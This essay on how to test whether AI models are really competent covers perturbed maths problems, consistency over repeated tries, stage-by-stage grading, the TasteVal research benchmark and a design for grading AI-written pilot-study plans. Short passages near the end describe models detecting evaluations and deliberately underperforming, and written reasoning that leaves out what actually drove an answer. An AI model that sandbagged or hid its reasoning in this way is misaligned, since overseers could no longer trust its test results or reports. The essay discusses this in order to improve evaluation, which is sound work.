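Methods that rely on correlations between models face a different objection. Suppose every laboratory adds more maths problems and more legal documents to its training data each year. Newer models will then do better at both maths and law, and the two scores will be highly correlated even if neither skill helps with the other. A laboratory that stopped adding legal documents would break the correlation. Human skills are also correlated partly because of shared schooling, but a school cannot change its pupils' whole education between tests.

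Many open models are also modified copies of one another, and a large family of similar models can make a correlation look far better established than it is. Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of 3,862 models, partly to avoid counting near-duplicates, while Kearns removed only those with incomplete results. Kearns acknowledges that his data can't show causation. To test for it, researchers would have to change a model's training and see which scores change together.

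The general-scales method avoids this problem because it estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. But it has a similar problem with items. In the 20 benchmarks, items that demand a lot of abstraction usually demand a lot of logical reasoning too (the correlation is above 0.8), so when a model fails one, it is hard to tell which ability it lacked.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods should be judged by whether they predict results on tasks the models haven't seen, so nobody needs to settle what the abilities really are. This is a good reply to someone who wants predictions. Zhou and colleagues' program passed such a test, and a company could use it to send the riskiest questions to a person instead of a model.

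It is weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities. According to the preprint, six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, but according to the *Nature* version, no smaller set came close to the full one in predictive or explanatory power. Either way, a rating can predict failure without measuring the ability it is named after. For example, a high rating for critical thinking might just pick out long and unfamiliar questions.

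Both studies also tested their predictions only on closed questions. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 when the items came from new benchmarks, even though those benchmarks had passed the same selection rules. Open-ended work differs more from the original items than those benchmarks do, so the predictions would probably be worse, but neither study measured how much worse.

The best evidence on open-ended work comes from Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the best grades, and they were also the top two in Lee's version of the index. If the index were unrelated to the grades, the top two of six models would match about 7% of the time. This suggests the index can help rank models on such work, though six models are too few to be confident. The index did not show how good the work would be, since even the models at the top of it in November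 did not meet the standard for an employee.

The Remote Labor Index could provide a stronger test because human evaluators have already judged several models on its freelance projects. Researchers could rate each client's brief on the 18 scales and see whether the ratings predict which projects a model completes.

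## Which test designs separate competence from its appearance?

A model that writes one good plan for a pilot study may be good at planning pilot studies. Or it may have read a very similar plan in training, been lucky, or received a request that already settled the hard decisions. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to make a change that would affect the result under one explanation but not another, much as Cronbach and Meehl did when they separated anxiety from ambition.

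### Remembered answers

A small change to a question should make a model fail if it has memorised the answer, but should have little effect if it can work the answer out. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) applied this idea by turning school maths problems from GSM8K into templates, so that a program could produce many versions of each with different names and numbers. Models generally scored lower when only the numbers changed.

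Mirzadeh and colleagues also added sentences that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Additions like this lowered some models' scores by up to 65%.

Those models are now at least two years old, but irrelevant details still cause mistakes. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring, in five rounds. When the models only had to answer, the red herring lowered their average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. When they also had to explain their answers, they got 62.2% of the ordinary versions right on average, and the overall average implies about 49% with the red herring. The best model got 83.4%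 of the ordinary versions right and the weakest 27.4%, so the loss for the best models could be much smaller than these averages suggest.

With or without the red herring, the models switched their final answer an average of about 0.7 times over the five rounds. Someone who checked a wrong answer by asking again would therefore often have got the same one.

A lower score on altered items doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals, because the changes may have made the items harder. If a word problem has Natalia selling clips to 4,817 friends instead of 48, the arithmetic is harder for anyone. Adding an irrelevant sentence may also mislead people, since exam questions seldom include facts that don't matter. Testers can check whether the altered items are harder by giving both versions to people, or to a model that finished training before the originals came out. If these comparison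 groups lose as many points as the tested model, memorisation doesn't explain the drop.

The choice of alterations also affects what a test measures. Jo and Wilson define ability as what remains after averaging over the natural ways of phrasing a question. A test that uses only the most confusing phrasings does not measure ability in this sense. It may help find weaknesses, but it will underestimate how well the model does for ordinary users.

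Testers can also invent tasks in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* did this with fictional languages. Each prompt described a language in plain English, including features rare or unknown in real languages, and gave no examples. A model that only continued with likely words would revert to ordinary language.

The experiment had three groups of tasks. The first tested whether a model used a feature because the instructions required it or only because the prompt had mentioned it. The second tested whether a model could disregard similarities in meaning when the rules made them irrelevant. The third required the model to translate text into a form that looked nothing like the original but kept the same relations between its parts. GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with its reasoning mode, and Qwen without it each produced 50 outputs per rule.

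At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Copying familiar word patterns can't easily explain these results, although those patterns still strongly influenced the outputs.

A few clear successes showed that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when it goes against the usual patterns, but not how often they will. The prompts stated all the rules of the strange languages, so the tasks had little in common with a vague request from a manager. A model that can work things out may still have remembered the answers to a particular benchmark, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

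### Lucky or patchy success

A model with 90% accuracy might have a 90% chance of getting each question right, or it might always get nine questions in ten right and always fail the tenth. One try per question can't show the difference. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of success on question *i*, then

accuracy = average of *pᵢ*

share of questions right on all *k* tries = average of *pᵢ*ᵏ

The table shows what happens over five tries with three models that all have 90% accuracy.

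| Chance of success on each question | Right on all five tries | Right at least once | Right by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 59% | 99.999% | 99% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 66% | 99.98% | 97% |
| 100% on nine in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly on each try, the share it gets right on all five tries is about 59% if its errors fall at random and 90% if they always fall on the same questions. A user can remove most random errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Asking again doesn't help with errors that always fall on the same questions, but the user can learn which questions to give to a person.

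*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models for this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

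The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and could solve every family given several tries. Under the strict rule, those five averaged 85.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made errors that were concentrated in a small number of families. It got 97.8% right on one try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered all 16 correctly in about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. A user who found out what the families with errors had in common could avoid most of the errors.

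Many of the wrong answers probably came from questions with pictures, since mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common types as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these visual mistakes than with text. The benchmark has more questions with images than without, so someone who works only with text would probably see fewer errors.

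Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes them look more common than they are, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions. People also get some of the questions wrong. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the leading models. A fair comparison under the strict rule would require people to answer each question 16 times too.

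Consistency matters more when an agent has to take many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it will fail more than half of 23-step tasks. Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual failure rate depends on how often they do.

Good answers to an open-ended problem can differ, so testers have to require that every plan be acceptable. This means someone has to grade each plan.

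How badly an AI fails can matter as much as how often. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a 2016 statistics contest. Each team had to write one program that would estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets the team couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the correct answers. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in 20 separate runs.

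Three of the 20 programs crashed. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. The two worst had typical errors of over 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 large. The causes were subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error.

Pass-or-fail marking would have hidden the size of these errors. The contest asked for a 95% interval around each estimate, meaning a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. One of the two programs came close to that target, but only because its intervals averaged 75 billion standard deviations wide. How often the intervals contain the true effect is a sensible measure, but on its own it could have made this program look good.

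An analyst who tried that program on one made-up dataset would have seen that something was wrong, so a harness that made the model run the same check might prevent the worst failures. The study also covers only one model, which is now out of date. It is better evidence about the size of the model's errors than about whether people are more consistent, because the human entries came from different teams that each submitted one method, while the 20 programs came from repeated runs of one model. To measure how consistent people are, researchers would have to give the same statistician the same task several times.

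### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

A teacher can often tell whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions, because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues argued in 2025 that this may not work for language models, which might answer the usual questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

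"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a test that first asks a model to define a concept. If the definition is right, the model then has to use the concept by recognising examples, writing one, or editing one. In the paper's best-known example, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. The tested models often failed to apply concepts they could define.

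One objection is that people also define concepts correctly and then fail to apply them. Students recite the definition of statistical significance but misread a result, and many people who know what a sonnet is couldn't write one. An AI's failures show a non-human kind of misunderstanding only if people who give equally good definitions do clearly better on the same follow-up tasks, so the test needs human results for comparison.

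The follow-up tasks also require other skills. To complete the poem, a model needs a word that fits the rhyme, the metre and the meaning, and it may fail to find one even if it understands the rhyme scheme. The model judged its own poem correctly, which fits this explanation. A third objection is that a person would try several words before writing one down, and a model that has to answer at once can't. Reasoning models can try alternatives first, so results from models without this ability are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

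Despite these objections, it is not safe to assume that a model that can explain a principle can also apply it. A model may explain why a pilot needs enough respondents and still propose forty when the pilot needs several hundred, so a manager who wants to use a model for planning should test it by having it write plans.

### Good results from bad work, and the reverse

A model can reach the right result by a bad method, such as recalling a fix or exploiting a clue in the test. It can also do almost everything well and get no credit because of a slip in the last line. Grading each stage of the work can reveal both cases.

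Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, did this with 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for postgraduates. Contestants get a practical problem described over several pages, decide what to assume, build a mathematical model, write code to solve it, and check whether the results make sense. Between 1.0 and 1.5% of participants win gold medals. Many approaches are acceptable, so the contest is more like the questionnaire pilot than an olympiad is.

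Liu and colleagues had a language model divide each problem into subtasks and write marking criteria for seven stages of each subtask, from identifying the problem to analysing the results. Experts checked and revised the subtasks and the criteria. The AI systems then wrote full reports, and an automatic grader marked them against the criteria.

The systems did nearly as well as experts at understanding and framing the problem. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for making assumptions, building the model and solving it, and typically 2 to 3 for writing code and checking results. Their usual failures were leaving out details and skipping checks, and they rarely went back to fix an early mistake. Larger AI models had the same weaknesses.

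None of this showed up under a more general rubric, which marked whole reports on qualities such as rigour and practicality and gave most of them between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10. The general rubric's agreement with the experts was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.673 for the stage-by-stage marks. The stage-by-stage marks may have agreed better partly because the experts marked the reports against the same criteria as the automatic grader.

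The results for the early stages probably overstate the systems' ability, because each problem came already divided into subtasks that experts had approved. Deciding how to break up a messy problem is a large part of understanding it. The results for the later stages may understate their ability, because a fixed procedure took the systems through the subtasks in order and assembled the answers into a report. A modern coding agent that can run its program, see it fail and start again might do much better. The systems also included small models and o4-mini from 2025, so the low marks for code no longer describe the best models. But newer models showed a similar weakness in carrying out ideas when Epoch AI tested them in October 2026.

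Marking by stage assumes that good work passes through the stages the marker expects. An expert might skip a formal model because a simple estimate settles the question, and lose marks for it. Testers therefore also need to look at the final result, and to investigate when it disagrees with the stage marks.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also model output and may omit what led to the answer. A tester can check by planting a hint, such as a note in the files that recommends 40 respondents. If the model's answer changes to 40 and the note doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. It is safer to grade the record of what the model did, such as which files it opened, which analyses it ran, and what it changed after seeing the results.

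### One skill hiding another

Suppose one model chooses a good experiment 90% of the time and carries out 40% of its experiments correctly, while another chooses well 45% of the time and carries out 80% correctly. If the two skills are independent, both models succeed on 36% of projects, so a test of whole projects can't distinguish them.

Jo and Wilson describe a family of measurement models for this situation, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models. In the version that requires every relevant skill,

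P(correct) = 1 − s if the test taker has all the skills the question needs, and g otherwise

Here, s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. A tester can work out which skill is missing by comparing results on questions that need different combinations of skills. But a research project is much harder to break down into skills than a question like "3 + 4 − 1", which needs addition and subtraction.

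The alternative is to hold one skill fixed. If a third party ran the experiments both models chose and did 80% of them correctly, the first model would succeed on 72% of projects and the second on 36%, which would reveal the difference in how well they choose experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this design to measure how well AI systems choose experiments. It has eight new tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, which were kept secret. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Other models watch the messages in both directions to keep the two agents in their roles.

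Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the researcher's job with the same coding agent and the same limits, at least two to a task, and took the best attempt on each task as the standard. They compared people and models by how much computing time they needed:

compute multiplier = time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

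Separating choice from execution might have changed the results, since a researcher who never sees the code could miss something important. So Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs in a second set of runs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with the separate coder. The two arrangements seem about equally good, but the uncertainty is large enough that one could be better by a third or more.

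The multiplier measures efficiency in reaching a score, but the quality of the final result, relative to the experts' results, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Efficiency may matter most to someone who pays for computing time, and quality to someone who needs the best possible result.

The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so some of its apparent progress could have been luck, which matters when planning pilots. The best human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

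TasteVal's tasks have a clear goal and quick, accurate feedback. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of the tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the lower figures don't show how models compare with people when the goal is unclear. Still, the design suits a study of open-endedness because it removes one feature that makes a task easy to test and leaves the others unchanged.

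The researcher in TasteVal never has to decide which problem is worth working on. *rTaste* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research by giving agents a paper and letting them choose what to test. In TasteVal, most of the models' better submissions combined known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 submissions they classified. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people.

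Using the same coding agent with every model also limits what we can conclude from the result. Anthropic makes both that agent and the top-scoring model, and a different agent might work better with another company's model. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that changing the agent could change the multipliers.

### Behaviour that appears only in tests

Models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. If a model then works more carefully or deliberately underperforms, its results show only how it behaves in tests. Testers can reduce this problem by using real requests that arrive in the same way as ordinary work, but they can't be sure that the model hasn't detected the test.

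### Testing whether a system can plan a pilot study

Suppose a company wants an AI system to plan its pilot studies. It first has to decide what "can plan a pilot study" means. It decides that the system meets this standard if, for more than 60% of managers' requests, the people who run the pilots would accept its plan without changes. With a lower standard, staff would have to rewrite too many plans.

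Over two months, the company collects 40 real requests and keeps the managers' wording, however vague. The requests have never been published, so the system can't have been trained on them. The system runs in the harness the company intends to use, and it can search the office files and ask the manager questions. Each manager writes down beforehand which decision the pilot should inform and answers questions from that note, so everyone who asks gets the same information.

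An experienced research assistant plans a pilot for each of the same requests, with the same access. An editor puts all 80 plans into one template, which removes most clues about who wrote them. Four graders each read 40 plans, one for each request, so every plan gets two independent verdicts and no grader sees both plans for the same request. At 20 minutes a plan, this takes each grader about 13 hours. A fifth person settles disagreements.

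The graders decide whether they would run the plan as it stands. They also grade its stages, including the aim, the use of past data, the sample and the analysis, and note how much harm any mistake would do. They would reject a plan that wastes an afternoon as well as one that would lead the company to drop a good product, but even a few plans of the more harmful kind may make the company refuse to use the system.

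Before anyone sees a plan, the company sets the pass mark at 30 of the 40. A system with a true acceptance rate of 60% would have a 3.5% chance of reaching it, while one with a true rate of 80% would have an 84% chance. The company also plans for unexpectedly harsh graders: if they accept fewer than 30 of the assistant's plans, it will compare the system with the assistant instead of using the fixed mark.

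For ten of the requests, the system also plans the unchanged request twice more and then works from altered versions. For the questionnaire pilot, the alterations might be these:

| Change to the request | What a competent planner would do |
|---|---|
| New wording, same facts | Write an equally sound plan |
| A mention that the office is moving to another floor | Ignore it |
| The manager expects completion to rise from 50% to 60%, where the original request gave 65% | Raise the sample from about 170 people per version to about 390 |
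| The manager cares about truthful answers, not completion | Measure something else, such as whether answers match the company's records |

The sample sizes come from a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A system that recommends 170 people in both cases hasn't used the manager's expectation, however well it explains sampling. One person can check these extra plans quickly by looking only at what should have changed and what shouldn't have.

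The graders could still be wrong about which plans will work, as the reviewers of AI research ideas were. So when the graders accept both plans for a request, the company tosses a coin to decide which one to run. The same staff carry out both kinds of plan, without knowing who wrote them, and record every change they have to make. After the pilot, the manager reports whether the results were good enough to make the decision in the note.

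If both plans pass for 30 requests, the company will run about 15 pilots of each kind. If about 70% of the pilots succeed, the margin of error on the difference between the system and the assistant would be about 33 percentage points, so the follow-up would detect only a large gap at first. The company can keep choosing between plans by coin toss on later requests until it has enough pilots to detect a smaller gap. It should also run a few of the cheap, harmless plans that the graders rejected. If most of those succeed, the graders were too strict, and the system may be better than its score.
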